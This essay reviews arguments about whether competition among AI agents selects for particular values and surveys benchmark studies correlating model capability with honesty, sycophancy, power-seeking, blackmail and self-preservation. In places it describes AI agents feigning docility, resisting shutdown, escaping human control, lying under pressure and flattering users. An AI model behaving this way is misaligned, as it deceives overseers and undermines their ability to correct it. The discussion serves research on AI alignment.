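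Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. This also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere could become a tyranny or halt progress. Whether that risk is worth taking depends partly on how likely locusts are. Hardly anyone would build one on purpose, so the danger is greater if competition itself produces them, as it would if Nick Land is right that means tend to become ends.

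### Scruples, dependants and caution

Less exotic values can also put an agent at a disadvantage. A paperclip maximiser can lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goal, while an agent with moral constraints has to forgo some of those opportunities. But constraints can also attract trading partners, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that values keeping its commitments. Christiano adds that a majority could agree to suppress unscrupulous competitors. Whether moral constraints are a disadvantage therefore depends on how easily others can detect them and how many others share them.

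Carlsmith also worries that the most competitive way to run an economy or a state might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but he thinks that record is too short to rule out a harsher system doing better. In the discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might build suffering into its strategy so that anyone who cared about suffering couldn't copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible.

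An agent that cares about people has to keep them alive. Feeding and housing a few billion people would cost a rich civilisation very little, and the cost would shrink as a share of its resources as it grew. But caring about people also makes the agent vulnerable to threats against them, and growth would not reduce that vulnerability in the same way. A rival could threaten to release an engineered plague, and the more the agent cared about people, the more it might concede. Christiano points out that the rival could be vulnerable too, because AI systems rely on complicated infrastructure that an enemy could attack.

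Some agents don't mind if their successors have different values, so they save the resources that more careful agents use to prevent this. Suppose careful agents pass on their values perfectly but leave 2% fewer successors than careless agents. In each generation, 5% of the successors of careless agents with value A have some other value instead, but remain careless. If careful agents and careless agents with value A start in equal numbers, then after 20 generations careful agents make up 40% of the population, careless agents with value A about 21%, and careless agents with other values about 38%. The share of careful agents fell, but the share of careless agents with value A fell further. Carelessness about values can therefore spread without helping the values that careless agents started with.

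Reckless agents can outcompete cautious ones because they keep the gains from risks that fall on everyone. Suppose a technology would raise an agent's share of resources from a half to two thirds, but with a 30% chance of destroying the world. An agent that wants to use its resources should refuse, because its expected share would fall to 0.7 × 2/3, or 47%. An agent that doesn't mind destruction accepts, and it has two thirds of the resources in every case where anyone survives. Christiano thinks this matters little because he expects people who want to destroy the world to be a greater danger than people who merely risk it. But agents can be reckless without wanting anything unusual. Carlsmith mentions agents that don't stop to think, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. The commenter who made the 20% estimate gives the example of a race to launch space probes, in which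 anyone who pauses to reflect may arrive too late.

### Whether bad values benefit most

An audience member asked Carlsmith whether such failures favour bad values in particular or could equally favour good ones. Carlsmith conceded that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose the rival from among all possible value systems, and it would be surprising if none of them had any advantage over good values. A bad value system with its own taboos or fragile things to protect would lose that advantage. He found some hope in this, since real competition may never produce the particular rival that would win. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale. For example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

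When capability and values fail to be independent, the advantage goes to agents that care about fewer things during the competition, who aren't exactly the bad ones. A sadist who wants to cause suffering now has to spend resources on it now, and followers of an ideology with many sacred sites have many places to defend. A patient utilitarian who will accept almost any means to maximise happiness in the distant future is as unconstrained during the competition as a paperclip maximiser. Agents with ordinary human morality are at a disadvantage because they care about many things at once, including honesty, safety, decent treatment of the weak and some enjoyment along the way.

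### Which values the argument makes neutral

The argument works for goals that an agent can postpone, that don't restrict how it acquires resources, and that don't require anything fragile to survive in the meantime. It also requires that developers can give an AI such a goal as easily as any other. Filling distant galaxies with happy people, paperclips or works of art could all qualify. Among equally capable agents with goals of this kind, selection would favor no goal much over the others, so chance and each goal's starting share would largely determine which one prevails.

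The argument doesn't show that values are neutral if they require spending during the competition, rule out profitable strategies or give rivals something to threaten. Such values may still succeed, but their success would depend on customers, voters or laws rewarding them. The argument also doesn't show that other agents would be safe from locusts, which benefit from spending that any agent with a further purpose would consider wasteful.

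Most people hold values of both kinds. They want a good life for themselves and their children, and many also care to some extent about the distant future. They could partly separate the two by putting some of their wealth in a fund that AI systems control and invest patiently for later generations. If those systems were aligned and as capable as their rivals, the fund could compete on nearly equal terms, and the long-run influence of human values would depend mainly on how much people put in at the start.

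## In which direction, if any, would competition push values?

Some values put their holders at a disadvantage while agents compete, so competition cannot be neutral among all values. Several critics go further and expect competition to push values in one direction, but they disagree about which. Some predict agents that care only about power or intelligence, others predict selfish agents, and others predict agents that cooperate and might even come to resemble people. Each prediction starts from how successful agents will behave, but agents with different values can behave alike, so their behavior does not settle what they will want.

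### Towards power and intelligence

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas imagines several superintelligent AIs that all make paperclips. A programming error removes this goal from one of them, which then only maintains and extends itself. Because it uses no resources on paperclips, it gradually displaces the others. Berglas compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stand for a long time but stays down once it falls. He concludes that every agent's single ultimate goal is to exist.

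That conclusion uses "goal" in an unusual sense. According to Berglas, an apple tree's genes have the goal of existing, and they produce apples to achieve it because people look after trees that bear fruit. On this view, the chess computer Deep Blue also played chess in order to exist, since its makers would have switched it off if it played badly. But Deep Blue had no concept of its own existence, and a commenter pointed out that engineers could build an AI that does one task and then shuts itself down. Berglas has described what selection favors, which may differ from what an agent values.

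His argument about the resources spent on paperclips doesn't depend on this use of the word. Suppose two equally large agents each earn 20% a year on their resources, and one spends a tenth of its income on paperclips, so it grows by 18%. After a century, the other is more than five times as large. But the paperclip maker could avoid this loss by waiting to make paperclips, like Shulman's space probes. A commenter added that an agent that wants only power can be impatient too. If it values a 25% chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50% chance tomorrow, a patient paperclip maker will probably beat it. This kind of competition favours patient agents, whether they want paperclips, power or happy people.

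The pencil example suggests a different danger. If agents sometimes lose their goals by accident and never regain them, those goals will disappear through transmission bias even if they don't make the agents less competitive. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to prevent such accidents, but the commenters disagreed about whether this protection would be worth what the agent gave up for it. Agents with changing rivals mainly need new strategies, rather than new values as some commenters thought, and a paperclip maker can adopt any strategy that it expects to produce more paperclips in the end.

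### The cost of keeping a goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more careful case that agents that value intelligence itself will tend to beat agents with "semantically thin" goals such as maximising paperclips. Its author accepts that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible and doesn't expect intelligent agents to become kind.

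1. An agent represents its goal in the concepts it uses to describe the world.
2. As it becomes more intelligent, it replaces some of those concepts. An AI that describes the world in terms of quantum fields still has to decide which arrangements of fields count as paperclips.
3. Keeping the goal therefore takes work after each change, and the agent may make mistakes.
4. An agent that values intelligence and open options avoids this work.
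5. In a long competition, even a small saving can be decisive.

Whether the saving is decisive depends on how often it recurs. If keeping their goal leaves paperclip makers with 1% fewer successors in every generation, their share of the population falls from a half to 27% in 100 generations. If this happens only once, their share falls to 49.7% and stays there. Updating the definition of a paperclip seems more like an occasional task. One copy can do the work and send the result to all the others, so the work per copy shrinks as the lineage grows.

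An agent that values intelligence would probably still have to decide what its goal means in each new set of concepts, because "intelligence" is at least as abstract as "paperclip". If the agent gets this wrong, it may pursue something that no longer helps it compete.

The usual reply to such arguments is that an agent can pursue intelligence as a means. A paperclip maker can study physics and collect computing power for as long as this serves its goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that such an agent would behave much like one that loved knowledge for its own sake, but doubts that its goal would survive long reflection, because the agent would have to keep wanting paperclips after realising that this desire was an accident of its training. But this discovery gives the agent a reason to change only if it already objects to accidental desires. Parents, for example,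 don't usually love their children less after learning that evolution shaped that love.

Jessica Taylor, who proved the theorem about coalitions behind Christiano's 99% figure, gives an example in which an AI does better if it learns to value a means as an end. Training an AI to play the video game Minecraft by rewarding it only for finishing the game fails in practice. If developers also reward it for exploring and finding resources, it is much more likely to finish, but it learns to pursue things they wanted only as means. Taylor suspects that something similar explains why evolution didn't simply give people a desire to maximise their descendants.

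In such systems, capability depends on values because the learner is limited. An agent that can plan the whole game can work out that it needs resources, even if it doesn't value them directly. The case for directly valuing means such as resources is therefore strongest for weak agents, but the LessWrong essay applies it to the most capable ones.

### Whether means become ends

The essay takes much of its argument from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that means tend to become ends. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's complaint that orthogonality makes values "transcendent in relation to intelligence", as if they came from outside it. Land points out that even defenders of orthogonality expect advanced AIs to share certain basic drives, which correspond to Bostrom's instrumental goals. In Land's view, these drives become the ends of intelligence itself rather than means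 to some further, arbitrary goal, and the highest of them is the drive for more intelligence, because more intelligence improves the pursuit of all the others.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* supports this with human history. An urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the oldest light in the universe, and a desire for status led to rockets, category theory and ruinous obsessions with chess. These examples suggest that goals change as minds become more capable. They are weak evidence that goals converge on intelligence, because the essay also mentions monasteries, birth control and concern for dead strangers. They also don't show that selection caused the change, since monasteries and birth control leave people with fewer descendants.

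Taylor proposes an intermediate view, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She denies that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. Some values depend on the agent's concepts, its language or its limited computing power, so they shift as it learns. But Taylor doesn't expect all agents to end up with the same values. Mathematical theories of ideal rationality allow an agent to have almost any preferences, so anyone who predicts convergence needs a separate argument for it.

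For example, suppose two agents want to protect wilderness, then learn that people have been shaping most forests for thousands of years. One might decide to protect all forests, and the other only places nobody has touched. The same fact would have changed both agents' values, but in different directions.

If Taylor is right, capability and values are not independent, because few highly capable agents will hold values that rest on concepts they have discarded. Competition could still favor no values over others. Agents revise such values as they learn or when they design successors, and those that revise them differently may compete equally well.

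### Simple replicators and early winners

A commenter on the LessWrong essay doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants are very successful because they fit their environments well. Small AI agents could copy themselves at almost no cost and steal useful tricks from rivals, so a huge, varied population of them might outcompete a few brilliant agents. How fast agents multiply depends on how much they earn relative to what they cost to run. If a sophisticated agent needs ten times as much computing power as a simple one but earns only five times as much, the simple agents will multiply faster.

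Another comment replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Both comments may be right. Simple agents could be the most numerous while sophisticated ones control most of the resources. The direction of selection would then depend on whether one counts copies or computing power.

An agent with an arbitrary goal might also win before selection has had time to remove that goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* calls this possibility "the real crux" and replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants, which would all take a great deal of intelligence. But the winner could use that intelligence as a means to its goal, and once it had no rivals, it could use whatever was left over to make paperclips without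 losing ground to anyone.

Berglas expects competition to continue even inside a single AI, among its components. For example, when someone writes a better theorem prover, the old one falls out of use. But the AI would choose which components to keep, and an AI that wanted paperclips would keep the ones that helped it make them. A component's own tendency to spread would matter only as far as the AI allowed, just as a farmer decides which cattle breed.

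### Towards selfishness

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who applied Lewontin's three conditions to AI agents, argues from four premises that the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

1. AI agents differ, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates.
2. Competition will lead people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until selection has more influence than design.
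3. Selection will then favour selfish agents.
4. The mechanisms that sustain altruism among animals and people will not make AI agents treat people well.

Few critics deny that AI agents meet the conditions in the first premise. Hendrycks supports the second with a story about a company whose AI has produced successful advertisements for a year. The company stops checking its work, gives it vaguer instructions and eventually lets it use a bank account and hire staff. Rivals that keep people in charge are slower and lose business. AI agents then begin to develop the next generation, and the original designers' intentions matter less and less.

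To support the third premise, Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is to its advantage. Similarly, an AI that a company can't easily remove from its operations will tend to outlast one the company can easily switch off.

As for altruism, people and animals often help those who can return the favour, but people may soon have little to offer AI. Animals also help their relatives, but AI agents resemble one another far more than they resemble us. Groups made up only of AIs could outperform groups that include people. Hendrycks also considers whether intelligent agents might discover that harming people is wrong. This would protect us only if AIs can discover moral truths by reasoning, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them.

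Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. An AI that takes a clerk's job can be selfish in this sense even if it only wants to process invoices correctly. Under this definition, the claim that selection favours selfish agents is close to a truism and leaves open what those agents value. Hendrycks also makes a stronger claim, that AIs able to edit their own code may come to value their own fitness above everything else, because any other value would put them at a disadvantage. Like Berglas's argument, this assumes that agents with other goals can't simply wait.

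### Breeding without blindness

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions are general enough to cover dog breeding, which has made many dogs obedient and gentle, partly because breeders killed aggressive ones or prevented them from reproducing. The selfishness of wild animals results from blind selection, in which nobody chooses which animals reproduce. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so they can select for docility.

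Boudry and Friederich argue that whether domesticated AI is safe depends on what the people in charge want. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army could deliberately select the most lethal weapons.

They also point out that AI developers borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign systems from scratch, which makes AI less like a population of animals with separate family trees. This affects hitch-hiking too, because if a developer can copy a rival's useful technique without copying the model, the technique can spread without the values that first accompanied it.

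One objection is that competition may prevent developers from choosing the agents they would like. Hendrycks argues that competition has already favoured powerful but opaque systems over ones that engineers could inspect. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Airlines with poor safety records lost customers, and governments imposed common standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early warnings that competition would erode standards.

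These examples show that competition doesn't always reward recklessness. But airline passengers have an unusually strong interest in safety because a crash could kill them. A company whose AI misleads other people's customers may profit from the deception, and its own customers may never object. When the harm falls on outsiders, preventing it depends more on regulation.

Deliberate choices can also add up to an outcome that nobody chose. Suppose careful companies do 90% of an industry's business, and companies whose AI agents cut corners do the rest. If the corner-cutters' business grows by 10% a year relative to that of the careful companies, the two groups will do equal amounts of business after about 23 years. Selection among the companies will have changed the population of agents, even though no company switched agents. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce such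 unintended results, though they don't think anyone has shown that selfish AI will be one of them.

A clever AI, unlike a dog, might also work out what people are selecting for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. They add that a Darwinian version of the objection would require deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The reply about selfishness is incomplete, because in Harris's model deception spreads whenever it gets a program copied, even if it first arose by accident and no program wanted to survive.

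The two sides agree on the most dangerous case. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated as long as people control its reproduction and feral once they don't. If AI agents copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would also expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They add that intelligent agents that escaped human control might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But if several such agents competed, their plans could still produce a population none of them wanted, as with the companies that cut corners.

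### Towards cooperation

In a December 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether intense competition destroys everything people value. Plankton compete fiercely for light in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, others evolve ways to exploit or resist it, and its advantage shrinks.

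For example, suppose agents with value A leave 2 − p successors, where p is A's share of the population, and all other agents leave 1.5. Value A spreads when fewer than half of agents hold it and declines when more than half do, so selection maintains a mixture. But selection can also favour the more common value, as in the earlier example where trades succeeded only between agents that agreed. Also, plankton are diverse in their bodies and ways of life, and AI agents could specialise in thousands of kinds of work while all wanting the same thing.

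Millidge argues that human values arose from competition. Affection and friendship help individuals find allies, curiosity leads them to explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. Many animals seem to have similar drives, and human societies turned them into abstract ideals such as justice and charity. Populations of AIs that faced similar problems might develop similar values. Millidge lists six conditions for this and considers whether AI agents would meet them.

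| Condition | Prospects for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain any one agent | Fails if one agent becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Dealings from which both sides gain | Harder if each agent has a single narrow goal, such as paperclips or staplers |
| A need to guard against betrayal and deception | May disappear if agents can read each other's minds |
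| Repeated dealings, memory and reputation | Probably better than among people |
| Good communication | Probably much better than among people |
| Too little computing power to work out every case | Fails if agents can always calculate whether betrayal pays |

A standard example from game theory shows why repeated dealings matter. Two agents make an agreement. Each gains 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single deal, each does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Now suppose they may deal again, and neither will ever trust a partner who has cheated. A cheat gains 5 once and 1 each time afterwards, while an honest agent gains 3 every time. The honest agent can expect to gain more in total if, after every deal, the chance of another is more than one half.

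The calculation works for any agent that wants resources, including one that cares nothing for its partner, so it supports a prediction about behaviour rather than values. Steven Byrnes's reply to Millidge centres on the difference between valuing friendship for its own sake and cooperating because it serves some other goal. People who cooperate as a tactic may do so from habit, without weighing the benefits each time, but Byrnes thinks such habits are fragile. As a child, he used to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped almost as soon as this was no longer useful. He argues that an AI that cooperated from habit would likewise turn on its allies once it noticed that betrayal would benefit it. Byrnes wants real friendship to exist in the distant future, and he doesn't value tactical cooperation for its own sake.

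He also doubts that AIs would need allies as much as people do. A person who acquires more land needs other people to work it, while an AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself.

Millidge mostly agreed. He maintained that competition can produce things we call good, because it did so in human evolution, but conceded that it doesn't do so systematically. Cooperation might be common without including people or leading to values we admire. Another commenter compared such a world to one of only corporations, which can make agreements and protect their reputations but have no value in themselves.

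AIs might also merge instead of competing. As Byrnes described the idea, an AI that wants paperclips and has 99% of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants staples. The resulting AI would give paperclips 99% of the weight and staples 1%. If every merger followed this rule, each value would keep its share of influence, and selection between values would stop once all agents had merged.

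### When selection can reach values

Most of these arguments combine a prediction about behaviour with a more controversial claim about values.

| Direction | Claim about behaviour | Claim about values |
|---|---|---|
| Power or intelligence | Successful agents will seek resources and become more intelligent | They will want these things for their own sake |
| Selfishness | Successful agents will spread at other agents' or people's expense | They will value their own fitness above everything else |
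| Cooperation | Successful agents will keep agreements and punish cheats | They will care about their partners |

Competition can select for some values over others only if values affect how agents behave or how others treat them. Values can affect behaviour when agents are bad at working out what would serve their goals, as in Taylor's Minecraft example. An agent that enjoys exploring may then do better than one that has to discover why exploring is useful. This effect should weaken as agents get better at planning.

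Values can also affect how well an agent does because others can see them. Suppose agents meet only once, with the same payoffs as before. Friends value keeping agreements for its own sake, while tacticians break them whenever they gain by it. If nobody can tell the two apart, a tactician gains 5 from a friend and 1 from another tactician, while a friend gains 3 from a friend and 0 from a tactician. Tacticians do better against both, so they spread. If agents can reliably see each other's values, friends can deal only with friends and gain 3 each time. Tacticians are left to deal with one another and gain 1, so friends spread.

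Millidge expects AIs to be able to read each other's code and internal states, which would make this more likely than among people. But the friends in the example value only one another. For people to benefit too, AI agents would have to insist that their partners treat people well, even though people give the agents nothing in return.

### A test with farming agents

The economist Sylvain Chassang studies this possibility in *Interactive Alignment*. AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and two farms have to trade to make beer. Each agent decides how much of its beer to give to people and invests the rest, and the more it invests, the more new farms it can expect to acquire. Each agent follows a short written constitution, which potential partners can read before deciding whether to trade. New farms inherit the constitution of the agent that acquired them.

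Agents that give beer away without conditions lose to selfish ones, because they have less to invest. They might protect themselves by refusing to trade with anyone who doesn't share. But in a population where everybody shares, an agent that drops this rule loses nothing, so the rule can gradually disappear and leave the population open to selfish agents. Chassang's solution is for agents to refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share or doesn't have this same rule. An agent that drops the rule then has no one to trade with. He proves that a large population of agents that strictly enforce this rule can resist any rare mutant.

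Its weakness is that mutants may not stay rare. Suppose strict enforcers give away half of their beer and trade only with each other, leaving selfish agents to trade among themselves. If selfish agents make up a share u of the population, they have u to invest on average, while enforcers have 0.5 × (1 − u). Selfish agents therefore grow faster once they exceed a third of the population. With only ten agents and very rare mutations in both directions, the formula in *Interactive Alignment* implies that enforcers would prevail only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

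Chassang therefore proposes pragmatic enforcers, which share, and refuse trades, only when they form a large enough majority. When they are in a minority, they behave like selfish agents, so selfish agents don't outcompete them. Under certain conditions, and if mutations are very rare, pragmatic enforcers are in complete control at least half of the time in a population of only pragmatic and selfish agents.

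He then tested four constitutions in simulations where an OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, made all the decisions. Each run lasted 100 rounds and began with 100 farms that shared one constitution, with 40 farms replaced each round. After each round, the model revised every constitution based on recent results. It also had a one-in-four chance of rewriting one principle from scratch. The table gives averages over ten runs.

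| Initial constitution | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also require partners to have a similar rule | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Adjust sharing and refusals to what others do | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

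Refusing to trade with selfish partners helped people, but the stricter rule gave them hardly any more beer than the simpler one because farms rejected so many productive trades. Pragmatic enforcers did best, although with ten runs per constitution the evidence for their lead is only moderately strong. Generosity declined under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, the share that went to people averaged about 6% across the three constitutions without the pragmatic rule. Agents were still rejecting many trades by then, even though much of the generosity that these refusals were meant to protect had disappeared.

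Selection may not have caused all of this decline. Some of it may be transmission bias, since the model revised the constitutions with productivity in mind and could include only ten principles, so advice about seeds could displace commitments to people. Replacing farms at random, instead of according to how much they invested, would show how much of the decline remains without selection.

The simulations measure behaviour, while the constitutions are closer to values. This difference matters most for pragmatic enforcers. In Chassang's mathematical model, a pragmatic enforcer in a small minority acts exactly like a selfish agent. It can keep its commitment to people because it can postpone acting on it, just as a patient paperclip maker can postpone making paperclips. But until enough others shared the commitment, these agents would give people nothing, even those who needed food.

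## Do capability and values vary together in existing AI models?

Chassang's simulated farms all ran on one language model, so they can't show whether more capable models tend to have different values. To find out, researchers give many models the same tests and correlate a measure of capability with a measure of some disposition. Most use Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both measures, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

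### Knowing what is right and acting on it

In an early comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounted for 71% of the variance in 26 chat models' results on those tests. It correlated this score with results on safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
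|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

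More capable models were much better at recognising moral considerations, but they flattered users more and behaved somewhat worse in the MACHIAVELLI games. *Safetywashing* calls the MACHIAVELLI correlation low because the paper is concerned with safety scores that rise automatically with capability. However, a correlation of −0.50 is as much evidence against independence as one of 0.50.

Models show the same gap between knowledge and behaviour when tested for honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide, then ask it neutral questions to establish what it believes. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Among the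 ten models with published rates, lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model without a consistent belief about a question can't lie about it, and that question then counts towards the model's honesty score. Suppose a weak model has beliefs about 50% of the questions, a strong one has beliefs about 90%, and both lie on half of those. The weak model then lies on 25% of all questions and the strong one on 45%, although they are equally likely to lie when they have a belief.

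TruthfulQA, by contrast, measures accuracy, and even its relation to capability depends on which models you compare. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a correlation between reasoning and truthfulness of −0.99 across eight sizes of one model family, Pythia, but above 0.78 among models with more than 7 billion parameters from several other families. The paper attributes the reversal to a critical size at which improving one ability stops harming the other. But the first correlation is within one family and the second is across several, so size may not be the whole explanation.

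### Whether preferences converge

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number used to predict each model's choices. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had more coherent preferences. The most capable models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) less than 1% of the time.

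More capable models also had more similar utilities. If this convergence is real, capability and values are dependent even if no value rises or falls on average with capability, as in the earlier example where all the highly capable agents were at 0. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes the convergence.

Measurement noise could produce some of the same pattern. Suppose all models have identical preferences, but random error makes up half of the variation in a weak model's measured utilities and a tenth of the variation in a strong model's. If the errors are unrelated, two weak models will show a correlation of 0.5 and two strong ones a correlation of 0.9. The strong models would appear to have converged even though all the models had the same preferences.

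*Utility Engineering* found different trends for different values. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force and more opposed to future changes in their own preferences. The second result concerns stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. Models had a moderate preference for other kinds of power and for the spread of AIs like themselves, with no clear trend as capability increased.

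*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) later challenged the claim about coherence. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the outcomes, from least to most desirable. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. They had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, and counted how often a model's choices were consistent with the whole order.

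| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

Every model was more coherent when given time to reason, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. It also favours decisive models, since a model that always picks the same side passes. Still, results from three model sizes from one developer are enough to show that coherence doesn't always rise with capability.

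A model's preferences can also depend on its deployment context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models ranked countries differently in different contexts. Most cross-model correlations therefore simplify by assuming that each model has a single set of values.

### Politics and flattery

Political leaning is one of the few dispositions that several research groups have compared across models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested a handful of open models on the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool, and placed each model on a scale from the leftmost party in parliament to the rightmost. All leaned left, by an average of 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for larger ones. Newer versions of Llama leaned about 3 percentage points further left than older ones of similar size.

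*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also found that larger models lean towards the libertarian left. Small models may look moderate because they answer less consistently. In the paper's test, answers that ignore the content of a question average out near the centre, so it interprets scores close to the centre mainly as a weak political signal. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that answers also vary by language, with the same models leaning furthest towards the libertarian left in English and giving more centrist or right-leaning answers in languages such as Turkish and Slovenian.

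Among leading models, values seem to depend more on the developer than on capability. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged about −8, which was not significantly different from zero. Grok's score suggests that a capable model need not lean left.

Results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, have become less uniform since *Safetywashing*. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models abandon correct answers less often when a user disagrees. In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to social cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that stronger models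 resist pressure better. OpenAI's o3 gave in to pressure 18% of the time and GPT-4.1 13%, though GPT-4.1 already agreed so readily without pressure that adding it could make little difference.

Task difficulty can reverse the result. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 adopted a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard maths problems, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did. The paper's explanation is that GPT-3.5 couldn't construct an argument leading to the hinted answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24% to 32% of the time, so its result on the hard problems doesn't show that it resists sycophancy.

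### Power, blackmail and general good behaviour

Severe misbehaviour is harder to correlate with capability when it is rare. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave models system administration tasks with opportunities to gain more access than they needed. An automated judge flagged power-seeking in only 1.8% of tasks, and the rate was low for every model tested, so there was little variation to correlate with capability.

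In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12 leading models ran competing businesses in a simulation, and misbehaviour was common enough to compare across models. The correlation between a model's profit when it ran a business alone and its rate of misaligned messages was −0.07. With only 12 models, the data are compatible with correlations from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the study can't rule out a substantial relationship in either direction.

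Correlations across a small sample of models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of agent-safety tests, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, but 0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, more capable ones tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.44). After the team added newer models and models from more developers, the correlation among all 40 weakened to −0.16, though this change could have been due to chance.

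Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a broader test of 24 models. The test used 904 conversations covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human oversight. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on others, though self-preservation was almost unrelated to the rest. Among the 19 models with a score on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, general good behaviour had a correlation of 0.72 with capability.

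Scores on this test differ greatly between developers. The three Claude models scored between 4.33 and 4.66 out of 5, while the three Mistral models scored between 2.92 and 3.16. Six developers have at least three models in the sample, for a total of 21 models. Differences between these developers account for about 85% of the variance in their models' published scores, compared with the 25% expected if the developer made no difference. The correlation of 0.72 may therefore reflect a few differences between companies more than any general effect of capability.

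### Shared ancestors

A correlation across models can arise entirely from differences between developers, as in the earlier example of two lineages. Biologists face the same problem with related species, and in 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution called independent contrasts. It replaces the traits of individual species with the differences in those traits between related species. The method can be applied to models as follows.

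1. Take two models that are each other's closest relatives and calculate the difference in each trait.
2. Divide each difference by the square root of the total branch length between them, because lineages that have been separate for longer have had more time to diverge. For AI, branch length might measure the amount of separate training.
3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor, which is an average that gives more weight to the model on the shorter branch. Lengthen the ancestor's own branch to allow for the uncertainty of the estimate.
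4. Repeat until one ancestor is left, then correlate the contrasts.

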